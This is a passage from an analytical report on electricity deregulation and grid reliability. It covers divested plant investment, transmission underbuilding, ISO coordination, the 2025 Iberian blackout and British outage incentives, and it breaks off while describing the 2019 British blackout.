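In *Gold-Plate or Glint*, Yozwiak (2025) followed 800 fossil-fuel plants from 1990 to 2010, including 273 that utilities divested. Merchant owners don't have to report their investments to FERC, so Yozwiak used each plant's capacity as a proxy for investment, because an owner who adds a generator or enlarges an existing one must have spent money on it.

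After divestiture, plants were on average 9.1 percent, or 47 megawatts, smaller than they would have been under regulation. Yozwiak estimates that this avoided about $25 billion of investment, with a plausible range of $9 billion to $41 billion. The reduction was 12.4 percent for plants that probably ran only at peak demand, and 3.5 percent for those that probably ran most of the time. Companies built new plants at similar rates near both groups, so new competitors do not explain the difference.

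Yozwiak considers the reduction efficient. The divested plants ran for fewer hours, but they used fuel just as efficiently, and the revenue they gave up was probably less than the investment they avoided. This supports the old complaint that regulated utilities build too much.

But when prices are capped, revenue understates the value of spare capacity, so some investment that looks wasteful in an ordinary year may be valuable in an extreme one. Yozwiak's measure also leaves out maintenance and protective equipment, such as the insulation that many plants lacked in the 2021 Texas freeze, because these don't change a plant's capacity.

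### The limits of the safety record

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for any of these studies to measure. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, there would be about a 95 percent chance that none of 48 reactors would have one over ten years. If merchant ownership made an accident ten times as likely, that chance would still be 62 percent. A decade without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the risk stayed the same. Hausman acknowledges that the link between fewer small incidents and a lower risk of disaster is an assumption.

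The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shows how that assumption can fail. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and had to rely on its emergency systems.

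The corrosion caused no fire or emergency shutdown, so it would not have appeared in those measures while it was growing. Enforcement action came only after workers found the hole. Until then, the NRC had considered the plant a good performer.

The regulated utilities of FirstEnergy, the company at the center of the 2003 blackout, owned Davis-Besse until 2005, so it was not a merchant plant when the corrosion occurred. A study that counted the reactor as divested from 2005 would count the corrosion as a pre-sale problem. Ohio had opened its retail market in 2001, so FirstEnergy may already have felt some competitive pressure, but the damage began in the 1990s.

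The case also shows how the cost of a shutdown can work against safety. In late 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse inspected for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the delay was largely meant to save the company money. The reactor then stayed closed for two years, so the delay was bad for FirstEnergy too.

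Hausman adds that the results may not apply to a plant that is about to close. The expectation of future profit gives an owner a reason to protect a reactor, but near closure the owner has little to gain from repairs whose benefits would come only after the plant shuts down. Safety then depends much more on the regulator. Merchant owners closed the Kewaunee reactor in Wisconsin in 2013 and Vermont Yankee in 2014 because the reactors were no longer profitable.

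## Was too little transmission built after generation was separated?

The US grid began to fall behind demand about fifteen years before states split up their utilities, so the split did not start the decline, though it may have worsened it in the Northeast. Spending on transmission lines has since risen several times over, but most of the money has gone to local projects, and companies have built very few lines between regions.

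### A line or a plant

Suppose a city needs another 3 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. A gas plant in the city could supply them at $60 each, or $180 million. A distant plant could supply them at $40 each, or $120 million, but it needs a new line that costs $40 million a year. An integrated utility can compare the totals, choose the distant plant and save $20 million a year.

Separate owners may each wait for the other to build, because whoever builds first takes a risk. A third company could also win the city's business by building a gas plant there. *U.S. Transmission Capacity* (Hirst 2004), a study for the utilities' trade group and the US Department of Energy, reports that developers in the Southeast built many merchant plants without enough lines to carry their power to distant cities.

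Market prices solve only part of this problem. When a line is full, power costs more at the city end, and the owner of an unregulated line can earn the difference in price. A difference of $20 per MWh brings in $60 million a year. But the new line narrows that difference. If it shrinks to $10, the owner takes in $30 million a year and loses money, even if the line saves the two areas together more than it costs.

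Hirst found that companies proposing unregulated transmission lines struggled to get long-term commitments from users. PJM had just begun giving private companies a year to propose a solution to each congested spot before it would recommend a regulated line. Most lines are still regulated, so regulators have to decide which customers pay for them.

### Paying for a line across a border

A transmission line from a state with cheap power to one with expensive power benefits some parties and harms others. In this hypothetical example, the line costs $40 million a year.

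| Group | Yearly gain or loss before paying for the line |
|---|---|
| Customers in the expensive state | $90 million |
| Plant owners in the expensive state | –$50 million |
| Plant owners in the cheap state | $35 million |
| Customers in the cheap state | –$15 million |

The four groups together gain $60 million, so the line is worth building. But if customers in the two states split the cost equally, those in the cheap state end up $35 million worse off, and their state commission has good reason to refuse. If customers in the expensive state pay the whole cost, they still end up $50 million better off, but the plant owners there will oppose the line. A third state that the line only crosses may gain nothing.

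The states may not even agree on the size of the gains. Of the 20 planning documents that Hirst reviewed, only two compared the costs of new lines with their benefits. But the conflict may be smaller than states assume. *Electric transmission value and its drivers in United States power markets*, a 2025 study, found that a line between two regions often benefits both, because the region with cheaper power changes from hour to hour.

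Links between regions were already limited before generation was separated. Integrated utilities had built most of the grid before the 1990s, mainly to serve their own territories. Keeping plants and lines in one company also doesn't settle disputes between states.

### The long decline

Hirst measured the grid by multiplying the length of each line by the power it can carry, then dividing the total by peak demand. This ratio rose from 1978 to 1982, then fell by 0.9 percent a year until 1992 and by 2.1 percent a year from 1992 to 2002. Investor-owned utilities' spending on transmission, adjusted for inflation, had been falling since 1975. Hirst also cites an estimate that this spending dropped from 10 percent of electricity revenue in 1970 to just over 1 percent by 1985.

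The first state reforms came in the late 1990s. Utilities may have held back earlier in the decade because they expected reform, but that can't explain a decline that began in 1982.

Hirst's yearly figures for each region allow a closer test. The table uses three-year averages because one hot summer can raise peak demand and make the grid look smaller by comparison.

| Region | Utilities around 2000 | Change, 1989–91 to 1995–97 | Change, 1995–97 to 2000–02 |
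|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | Mostly integrated | –14% | –11% |
| Florida | Integrated | –11% | –8% |
| Texas | Integrated until 2002 | –12% | –11% |
| New York and New England | Mostly separated | –3% | –15% |
| Mid-Atlantic | Partly separated | –6% | –11% |
| United States | Mixed | –11% | –7% |

The ratio fell substantially in the Southeast and Florida, where utilities stayed integrated. But the decline sped up in the Northeast and the mid-Atlantic just as those regions restructured, while it slowed in the country as a whole. This contrast is the best sign in the data that separation discouraged building transmission.

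The evidence that the reforms reduced transmission construction is weak. Hirst says New England had built very little transmission for about 15 years before 2004, so the reforms did not cause construction there to stop. The records are also poor. Almost a fifth of the year-to-year changes show a region losing lines, which Hirst considers highly unlikely because utilities normally replace old lines rather than remove them.

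A falling ratio doesn't prove there were too few lines, either. Companies were building gas plants near cities, which reduces the need for long lines, and better equipment can let existing lines carry more power. The first lines to fail in the 2003 blackout were carrying less than their limits. Hirst expected utilities to build enough to keep the grid reliable, but not enough to bring cheap power from far away.

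### More money, few long lines

Spending then recovered. Investor-owned utilities invested $2.7 billion in transmission in 1997 and $14.1 billion in 2012, according to EIA's *Investment in electricity transmission infrastructure shows steady increase* (2014). The economist Richard Schmalensee (2024) puts US transmission investment at about $25 billion a year in 2020–23, and says that most of it earned generous regulated returns and most of it brought only modest gains in reliability.

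The US Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) shows that companies built, upgraded or rebuilt 85,000 miles of line from 2016 to 2024, at a cost of about $13 billion a year. This spending is lower than Schmalensee's figure partly because the Department counts only lines that entered service, and because some projects have no reported cost.

Two-thirds of those miles were at 69 or 138 kilovolts (kV), the low end of transmission voltages. Of about 9,400 miles a year, only about 150 connected one region to another or to a foreign country. Companies built 38 percent of the miles mainly for reliability and less than 1 percent mainly to relieve congestion, although congestion cost an estimated $11 billion in 2023.

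Construction of large lines fell while total spending was high. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), a group that campaigns for more transmission, counts nearly 4,000 miles of new lines rated at 345 kV or more in 2013 and 888 miles in 2024.

The lack of links between regions matters most in emergencies. The Department of Energy found that most congestion costs fall in 5 percent of hours, often in cold weather or when demand is high. Texas could import little power during the 2021 freeze, while its neighbors drew on plants far to the east.

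The way regulators pay for transmission helps explain why companies build local lines. Joskow (2024), in *The Expansion of Incentive (Performance Based) Regulation of Electricity Distribution and Transmission*, explains that authority over transmission prices has largely moved from the states to FERC since the late 1990s, especially where utilities unbundled. FERC relies mainly on formulas that pass costs through to customers and give companies little reason to economize. A utility can earn a return on a local line without persuading a neighboring state to share the cost.

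Texas's experience suggests that separating generation does not in itself prevent transmission from being built. Hirst noted in 2004 that ERCOT, unlike some other regions, could plan and build new lines promptly. According to Grid Strategies' *Fewer New Miles*, a state program added 2,400 miles of line between 2010 and 2013, which helped connect new wind farms. From 2016 to 2024, companies in ERCOT built 6.2 miles a year for each million MWh of yearly demand, the highest rate of any region. In most of Florida, where utilities are still integrated, the rate was 0.53.

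Texas has more wind and open land than Florida, so ownership doesn't explain the whole difference. Unlike most regional grids, ERCOT's also lies within one state, so a single commission can approve a line and decide who pays.

### Profiting from a missing line

A utility that still owns power plants may have a reason to block new transmission lines, because a line can bring in cheaper power from rivals. Hausman (2025), in *Power Flows*, measured this incentive in the MISO and SPP regions, where most of the fossil-fuel plants studied belong to investor-owned utilities.

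The study estimated the running cost of every large fossil-fuel plant in each hour. It then compared the cost of meeting demand under existing transmission limits with the cost if power could flow freely and no wind farm had to cut output for lack of lines. In the working-paper version, Hausman (2024) put the extra cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in 2016–20. The extra cost rose to about $2 billion in 2022, as gas became more expensive and operators cut wind farms' output more.

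If power had flowed freely in 2022, four companies would together have lost $1.3 billion in net revenue, according to the published version of the paper. The working paper put their loss at $1.6 billion, including $930 million for Entergy Arkansas and Entergy Louisiana, two subsidiaries of a Gulf Coast utility. Wind farms would have gained about $800 million, but the gain would have been spread across hundreds of sites, so few owners had as much reason to campaign for a transmission line as the four companies had to oppose one.

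Hausman connects these figures to Entergy's record. The US Department of Justice investigated whether the company had used its control of transmission lines to shut out rival gas plants, and Entergy then joined MISO. Critics have since accused Entergy of stalling MISO's planning. They say Entergy twice cited a lack of lines to justify building a new plant, then argued that the plant made new lines unnecessary. Some critics represent renewable energy companies, which would profit from new lines.

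Entergy denies any such motive. A spokesman told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the company's profits don't depend on how often its plants run, because customers receive all the revenue from operating them. He also said that congestion in the area had not been costly enough to justify new lines.

The first argument holds for fuel and power sales in a given year, but not necessarily for long-term profits. Hausman notes that a shortage of lines can justify building new plants and keeping old ones open, which adds to the investment on which the utility earns its return. The second argument is harder to dismiss, because Hausman did not estimate what new lines would cost. She shows that Entergy had a strong motive to block lines and estimates the cost of congestion, but she doesn't show that its opposition stopped a line worth building.

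When a utility sells its power plants, its wires company no longer has plants to protect, but the new owners do. They can oppose transmission lines in planning meetings and before state commissions. In a follow-up study of the whole country, Hausman and two coauthors estimated that better transmission links between regions would have saved $3.4 billion to $5.0 billion in generation costs in 2023. *Hausman* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that power producers in the Northeast, the Southeast and California would lose revenue. Merchant companies own many of the plants in the Northeast and California, so selling plants transfers the motive to block lines to the new owners rather than removing it.

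### European evidence

A statistical study covering 16 European countries from 1998 to 2008 tested the effect of separation on investment more directly. Its results suggest that splitting up integrated companies reduced investment in both power plants and networks, while opening the market to new companies increased investment.

Lower investment doesn't necessarily leave customers worse off, because the integrated companies may have built more than customers needed. The studies of network reliability described earlier conflict, so they don't settle the question.

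Other European economists expect separation to increase investment in links between countries. Their argument, which resembles Hausman's, is that an integrated company may keep its links weak so that imports can't compete with its own plants. A study that adds up all network spending can't test this well, because a country could spend less on local wires and more on links with its neighbors.

By contrast, Cicala found that US utilities invested more in their wires after giving up their power plants. Different payment rules may explain this, but total investment doesn't show in either case whether companies built the most useful lines.

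### Federal planning rules

FERC's Order 1000, issued in 2011, required utilities to take part in regional planning and to share the cost of regional lines roughly in proportion to the benefits. It also ended existing utilities' right under federal rules to be first in line to build projects whose cost a region shares. Little competition has followed. The Department of Energy found that utilities working in their own territories built 98 percent of the transmission miles completed from 2016 to 2024.

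Order 1920, from May 2024, requires utilities and grid operators to plan at least 20 years ahead and to repeat the planning at least every five years. They must consider several possible futures, measure a set list of benefits, and propose in advance how customers will share the costs. Their filings must include any cost-sharing method the states have agreed on, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law-firm publication. The order doesn't require anyone to build lines, and it deals mainly with planning within regions.

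Opponents, including several states, challenged the order in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They argue, among other things, that Congress never clearly gave FERC this power and that the order treats states unequally. A brief from the California Attorney General (2026) and other supporters disputes these claims. The case was still before the court in February 2026, according to *FERC's Grid Planning Policy Revamp Is Proper, 4th Circ. Told* (Goldberg, 2026).

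Some regions have approved new lines anyway. MISO's approvals total $21.8 billion and include a 765 kV network, and Texas has approved its first 765 kV lines as part of a $33 billion plan. Links between regions have less support. The federal government has canceled three proposed transmission corridors, where FERC might have been able to approve lines that states had refused. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* calls the corridor process ineffective and instead points to loans for utilities, including $1.6 billion in guarantees for rebuilding nearly 5,000 miles of existing line.

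## Can an independent system operator coordinate reliability among separate firms?

An independent system operator (ISO) monitors a whole region's grid and directs power plants owned by many companies. It can't repair those plants, and it has almost no money of its own to lose if it makes a mistake. How well it coordinates reliability therefore depends on the rules for everyone connected to the grid and on whether anyone checks compliance.

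### From years ahead to the last seconds

| Time before delivery | What the ISO does | What it needs from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Forecasts demand and identifies the lines the region needs | Someone to build the lines |
| Months or weeks | Approves or postpones planned maintenance | Accurate reports of what needs repair |
| One day | Schedules plants for each hour and buys reserves | Plants with fuel and staff |
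| About five minutes | Adjusts plants' output to the cheapest mix the lines can carry | Correct meter readings |
| Seconds | Sends automatic signals that correct the frequency | Working controls at the plants |
| In an emergency | Orders load shedding | Utilities that switch off local lines |

The ISO's approval of maintenance matters because plant owners often want to do repairs in the same weeks. Suppose a region has 27,000 megawatts (MW) of plants, expects demand to peak at 20,000 MW in a week in April, and wants 2,500 MW in reserve. Owners can then take 4,500 MW out of service. If they ask to take out 6,000 MW because power is cheap that week, the ISO has to move 1,500 MW of repairs to another time. Without the ISO, each owner might not know what the others were planning.

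An ISO usually can't build a line, trim a tree or buy gas for a power plant. It can order a plant to run, but the plant won't run if a critical valve has frozen. FERC can't fill all of these gaps. Joskow notes that FERC has no authority to order a company to build a transmission line or to make a utility join an ISO, so it offers a higher return to utilities that join.

### What companies gained by joining PJM

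The best-known evidence that an ISO improves coordination concerns the cost of power. *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Mansur and White, 2012) studies what happened when American Electric Power (AEP) and other Midwestern utilities joined PJM in 2004. Before that, companies arranged trades between the two areas one at a time. A trader could not easily tell whether a sale would overload a line that other companies were using, so some profitable trades never happened.

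PJM instead collected offers from all the plants and calculated the cheapest combination that the lines could carry. Trade between the areas grew and their prices moved closer together. Mansur and White estimated the gain at about $160 million a year, far more than the cost of the change. AEP still owned both plants and lines when it joined, so the gain came from shared operation and did not require separate ownership.

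These are savings from trade, and the study did not test whether customers had fewer outages. Better information about crowded lines should help operators avoid overloads, but an ISO that uses the lines more fully may also leave a smaller safety margin.

### An operator with nothing to lose

Joskow argues that US system operators have weak incentives because they are nonprofits that recover their costs from members every year. The New England ISO had a budget of about $200 million in 2023, roughly 650 employees, and $100 million of assets financed by debt. The companies whose lines it ran had invested about $20 billion and collected about $2.7 billion a year.

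A $50 million fine from a regulator would equal half of this ISO's assets. The ISO has no shareholders who could pay the fine, so it would pass the cost to the line owners and eventually to their customers. The fine would add less than 2 percent to what the owners collect in a year, and the managers who made the mistake might lose nothing.

Defenders of the nonprofit model can reply that public oversight takes the place of shareholders. FERC approves most ISOs' rules, board members cannot hold a financial interest in the companies that use the market, and officials can remove an ISO's leaders, as happened at ERCOT after the 2021 blackouts. An ISO also has little reason to save money by cutting reserves, because it has no profits to protect.

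Joskow thinks dismissals are too blunt for anything but extraordinary failures, and that complaints to FERC improve performance slowly. Customers can't hold ERCOT accountable through lawsuits either, because it is immune from them. He suggests that independent experts judge each ISO against published targets, and that managers' bonuses depend on the result. The New England ISO's proposed 2024 budget already included about $20 million in incentive pay, so this would not require shareholders or much new money. But the targets would have to give enough weight to rare disasters, or managers could earn full bonuses for years while a serious weakness went unnoticed.

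### Mandatory standards

In 2003 nobody could fine MISO or FirstEnergy for breaking reliability standards. Congress changed this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made standards binding on the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system, including city-owned utilities and cooperatives.

FERC chose NERC to write the standards. Industry experts draft them, companies and other interested groups vote on them, and NERC's board sends the result to FERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a problem, but it can't write the text itself. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. FERC can also investigate on its own.

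The first 83 standards, including one on clearing trees from major lines, took effect in June 2007. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, and it has since risen with inflation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light, an integrated utility, agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

The standards apply to every company on the grid, so they can replace some of the control that an integrated utility had over its own divisions. But the 2005 law does not let NERC or FERC use them to order new plants or lines, or extend them to adequacy or safety. The industry votes on the standards and can slow or weaken them. Fining an ISO also still raises the problem of who pays.

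Binding rules did not end cascading blackouts. In September 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona led to a blackout that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and northwestern Mexico. Investigators again found that operators had planned poorly and could not see enough of what was happening on neighboring systems.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, in parts of Spain for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by a cascade of plants disconnecting because the voltage was too high.

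Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, depended on the other companies that own the power plants, much as an ISO would. It is not strictly an ISO, because it also owns the high-voltage lines and its parent company, Redeia, has shareholders.

Voltage rises when a grid has too much reactive power. Lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage is harder to control on mild, sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants had to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, while renewable plants only had to keep theirs in a fixed ratio to their output. Each day the operator worked out how many conventional plants it needed for voltage control.

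The fixed ratio could make a voltage problem worse. A solar farm producing 100 MW might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10, even if the voltage was already too high.

A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the panel's findings on each part of this arrangement.

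| Who | Responsibility | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red Eléctrica | Schedule enough conventional plants and switch shunt reactors by hand | Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest |
| Conventional plants | Match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time | Some fell short, and the rules attached no economic consequence |
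| Renewable plants | Keep a fixed ratio | They absorbed less as their output fell |
| All plant owners | Set protective equipment to tolerate high voltage | Many settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs |
| Regulators | Set voltage limits and duties | Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, which left little or no margin before plants disconnected |

Operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power they needed and what plants were supplying, according to pv magazine. They could therefore schedule enough conventional plants without knowing that some were supplying too little reactive power.

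In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings partly by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. From 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, and in the next 21 seconds the grid lost another 1,655 MW. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers does not correct excessive voltage and can raise it.

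*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research center UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines. UKERC adds that renewable plants could have controlled voltage if the rules had required it. Red Eléctrica had asked for that rule change and was waiting for regulators to approve it.

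### Who was to blame?

The panel said its report did not assign liability, and both sides have used its findings. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) maintains that the operator "did not fail" and did not break any rule in a way that led to the blackout. It cites the panel's simulations, in which the blackout did not happen when the underperforming conventional plants absorbed more reactive power.

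The large utilities blame the operator. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), their association, Aelec, says Red Eléctrica ran the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning machines, after repeated warnings about voltage. Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented* (2025) reports that a study Aelec commissioned also found too little capacity to absorb reactive power.

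The simulations don't settle this argument, because the extra absorption could have come either from the scheduled plants absorbing as much as they were required to or from the operator scheduling more plants as a precaution. A careful operator would have allowed for some plants underperforming, especially when they faced no penalty for it. But Red Eléctrica would have had to pay for that precaution, at customers' expense, because other companies were not meeting their obligations.

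Both sides have a financial interest in the answer, and the panel was not fully independent either. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's regulator, the CNMC, among the panel's members, though experts from Austria and Hungary led it. The Spanish government's investigation reached similar conclusions in June 2025. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) summarizes the government's findings as too little voltage control, poor planning and plants that disconnected too early.

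The CNMC opened cases against several companies in April 2026. CNMC (2026) warned that these cases concern possible rule-breaking, some of it on days other than the day of the blackout, and do not in themselves identify who caused the blackout. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor violations, by early December. Only three cases were in the most serious category, including those against Redeia and the large utility Iberdrola. Cases can last up to 18 months, so some may continue into late 2027.

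Separation contributed to the failure because the operator relied on other companies for a service that it could not observe properly, and it could not penalize them for withholding it. Separation does not explain why Red Eléctrica switched its own reactors by hand. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator also criticized how the operator coordinated the recovery and warned that nobody had fully tested the restoration process.

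Spain has since begun to fix the arrangement. By April 2026, plants with 12,500 MW of capacity were providing a new voltage-control service. Renewable, waste-burning, and combined heat and power plants accounted for 4,500 MW of that capacity. The panel also urged regulators to check compliance and back the rules with economic incentives.

Such incentives need careful design. In November 2026 the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 percent, citing its heavy use of gas plants to stabilize the grid and its forecasting errors, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Red Eléctrica's shareholders bear such a cut, whereas a nonprofit ISO has no shareholders. But an operator that loses money by running extra plants for safety has a reason to run fewer of them.

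### Britain's public operator

Britain decided that its electricity system operator should not belong to a company that owned transmission lines. National Grid owned the high-voltage network in England and Wales and also operated the system for all of Great Britain. In 2019 it moved the operator into a legally separate subsidiary, but Ofgem, the energy regulator, concluded in 2021 that this separation was not enough.

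Its main concern was a conflict of interest. The operator advised on which lines Britain needed, and its parent, National Grid, could earn a regulated return by building some of them. National Grid would gain much less if the operator recommended paying customers to use power at other times. The government also wanted advice that rival companies would trust and a single body to plan electricity and gas together as Britain cut emissions. A power cut that disconnected more than a million customers in August 2019 had added to Ofgem's doubts about how the operator worked.

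After Parliament passed the Energy Act 2023, the government bought the operator for £630 million. On October 1, 2024, the operator became the National Energy System Operator, a public corporation licensed by Ofgem.

The purchase ended an experiment that interested Joskow, in which an expert panel used its judgment to decide a for-profit operator's rewards and penalties. The new body has no private shareholders to bear a penalty, so Ofgem faces much the same difficulty as FERC does with American ISOs. Britain accepted that weakness to get an operator whose owner does not profit from building more lines.

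## Did quality incentives protect reliability in privatized Britain?

The companies that own Britain's power lines have private shareholders, unlike the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO), so Ofgem can influence them through their profits. Ofgem lets them earn more when customers have fewer and shorter outages, and reduces their earnings when service gets worse. Ordinary outages have become less common since the early 2000s, and these incentives probably helped. The incentives do much less to prevent rare, severe failures.

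### Why a price cap can harm service

After privatization in 1990, Britain capped what local network companies could charge instead of reimbursing their costs. Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, gives the basic formula:

Next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation – X)

X is the yearly efficiency gain that the regulator expects. With inflation of 3 percent and an X of 1.5 percent, a £100 charge rises to £101.50. A company that cuts its costs further keeps the savings until the next review, usually five years later.

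A company gains as much from a pound saved by trimming fewer trees as from a pound saved by better management. Joskow adds that companies may hope to use a worsening reliability record to argue for a larger allowance at the next review.

Joskow, a director of National Grid when he first wrote his account, describes how Ofgem set the limits for 2005 to 2010. For each of the 14 local networks, it added up five years of allowed operating costs, depreciation, taxes and returns on investment. It then set prices to bring in the same total, after discounting later years. Ofgem used statistical comparisons between companies to judge their operating costs.

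Investment was harder to compare, because a network with old cables needs more of it. Ofgem hired engineers to review each company's investment plan. A company whose plan matched the engineers' estimate could keep 40 percent of any underspending, while one whose plan was 40 percent higher could keep only 20 percent. This discouraged companies from exaggerating their needs, but they could still gain by postponing necessary work. Ofgem therefore reserved the right to take back savings that came from worse service.

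### Paying for quality

Britain's first financial protection for customers was a set of guaranteed payments introduced in the early 1990s. Under the 2005 rules, a household that lost power in normal weather received £50 after 24 hours and £25 for each further 12 hours, or £150 for three days. In severe weather, payments started at £25 and were capped at £200. Joskow calculates that the normal rate was worth roughly £2,500 per megawatt-hour (MWh) not delivered. Companies owed nothing for two-hour outages, however often they happened.

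Ofgem later added rewards and penalties based on average interruptions per 100 customers and average minutes lost per customer, which are close to SAIFI and SAIDI. From 2005 a company could gain or lose up to 3 percent of its revenue. Joskow asks whether Ofgem put the right amount of revenue at risk for quality and answers, "Nobody really knows." Ofgem set the payment per minute by dividing the revenue at risk by the range of performance it wanted to cover, rather than basing it on what an outage costs customers.

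Suppose a company has 2 million customers and a target of 60 minutes lost per customer. It earns £200,000 for each minute below the target and loses the same for each minute above it, about the average rate for 2007–08. If its customers lose an average of 52 minutes, it earns £1.6 million.

| Decision | Change in yearly costs | Minutes lost | Change in profit under a price cap alone | Change in profit with the incentive |
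|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more repair crews | +£1.2 million | 52 | –£1.2 million | +£0.4 million |
| Trim fewer trees | –£1.0 million | 68 | +£1.0 million | –£0.6 million |
| Trim fewer trees, causing extra outages only in storms that the scheme excludes | –£1.0 million | 60 | +£1.0 million | +£1.0 million |

The incentive makes repair crews profitable and ordinary neglect unprofitable, but it has no effect on neglect that causes outages only during the storms it excludes.

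Ofgem reviewed the whole system between 2008 and 2010 and replaced it with RIIO, which Joskow spells out as Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs. Companies still have a revenue limit and interruption targets, but they also commit to results such as faster connections and a lower risk of equipment failure. The current limits for local networks run from 2023 to 2028. According to *National Grid $15.6bn plan to Ofgem for UK electricity upgrade* (Mishra, 2026), National Grid has proposed spending up to £12 billion on its local networks in the following five years.

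### Did outages decline?

The trend in Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) begins in 2001–02, eleven years after privatization, so it can't show how the first price caps affected service. Ofgem reports that both the number of interruptions and the minutes lost have clearly fallen since then.

The electricity network in the South West of England had 100.7 interruptions per 100 customers in 2001–02. National Grid's *Key performance targets* reports 59.0 for 2024–25, which was above Ofgem's target of 51.4 but about 40 percent lower than in 2001–02. Changes in the counting rules may account for some of the drop.

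More than two-thirds of this decline had happened by 2003–04, when the network had 71.0 interruptions. Ofgem did not raise the incentive rates until 2005, so the stronger incentives can't explain most of the improvement. An earlier, weaker version of the scheme may have contributed, but milder weather or investment the company had already planned may have too.

Companies also earned some rewards for improvements they had already made. Ofgem set the South West's target for 2005–06 at 84.5, the average of the three years from 2001 to 2004. At £100,000 per interruption, the company would have earned £1.35 million just for repeating its 2003–04 result. Using an average protects a company from a target based on one lucky year, but it also means a reward doesn't prove the incentive worked.

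All 14 networks came under the scheme, so researchers can't compare them with similar British companies outside it. The British record is therefore consistent with the incentive having helped, but researchers can't tell from it how large the effect was.

Ofgem deliberately made the current targets difficult. In 2024–25, 10 of the 14 networks met their target for the number of interruptions, but only three fully met their target for minutes lost. Net penalties were about £21 million, down from about £30 million the year before. Companies were also behind schedule on reducing the risk from aging equipment. After two years of the five-year period, they had achieved between 22 and 36 percent of the planned reduction, and most had spent less than Ofgem allowed. All forecast that they will catch up.

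These results leave out severe weather that meets Ofgem's criteria, and Ofgem had not yet checked the companies' claims when it published the results. The exclusion keeps a company from losing money through bad luck, but it can greatly affect how customers see the scheme. SP Energy Networks' *Distribution Annual Performance Report 2024/25* states that one winter storm affected more than 190,000 of its customers and another affected more than 265,000. In the same year the company earned £2.1 million for its interruption record, the largest such reward in the country.

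### Evidence from Italy and Latin America

Italy's regulator has paid for quality since 2000, and detailed records from Enel, the country's largest network company, allow a closer test. In *Incentives to Quality and Investment*, Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi studied 115 areas served by Enel from 2004 to 2009.

The regulator multiplied the minutes saved or lost against the target by a value from a customer survey. The value was 18 euro cents per minute for each kilowatt of average demand from households and 36 cents for each kilowatt from other customers. In a district with average demand of 50,000 kilowatts from households and 100,000 from businesses, each minute was worth €45,000. The household rate equals €10,800 per MWh, several times the British guaranteed payment.

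Cambini and colleagues found that incentive payments predicted later investment, but investment did not predict later payments. Penalties were followed by more investment in the areas with the longest outages, and rewards were followed by more investment only in the areas with the shortest. Neither made a significant difference in areas with outages of intermediate length. Doubling the average penalty in the worst areas was associated with a rise in yearly investment from 5.8 to 6.2 percent of the value of existing equipment.

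The effect is modest, and the study covers one company with no comparison group outside the scheme. But it also links particular investments to shorter outages. Raising the share of underground cable by one percentage point was associated with 2 to 4 fewer minutes lost a year, from an average of 56. The quality improvement cost the average household about €2 a year.

The Latin American study described earlier found much larger improvements, with outage time falling 40 percent after regulators introduced financial incentives. This and the Italian results make it more likely that the incentives had a real effect in Britain. Neither study shows that the incentives prevent extreme failures, and the Italian figures exclude exceptional events and faults on the transmission grid.

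### Three failures that barely change the average

In August 2019 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Two large power plants and many small generators disconnected almost at once, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers to stop the fall in frequency. Power returned within about 45 minutes, but some trains could not restart without a technician, and rail delays lasted much longer.

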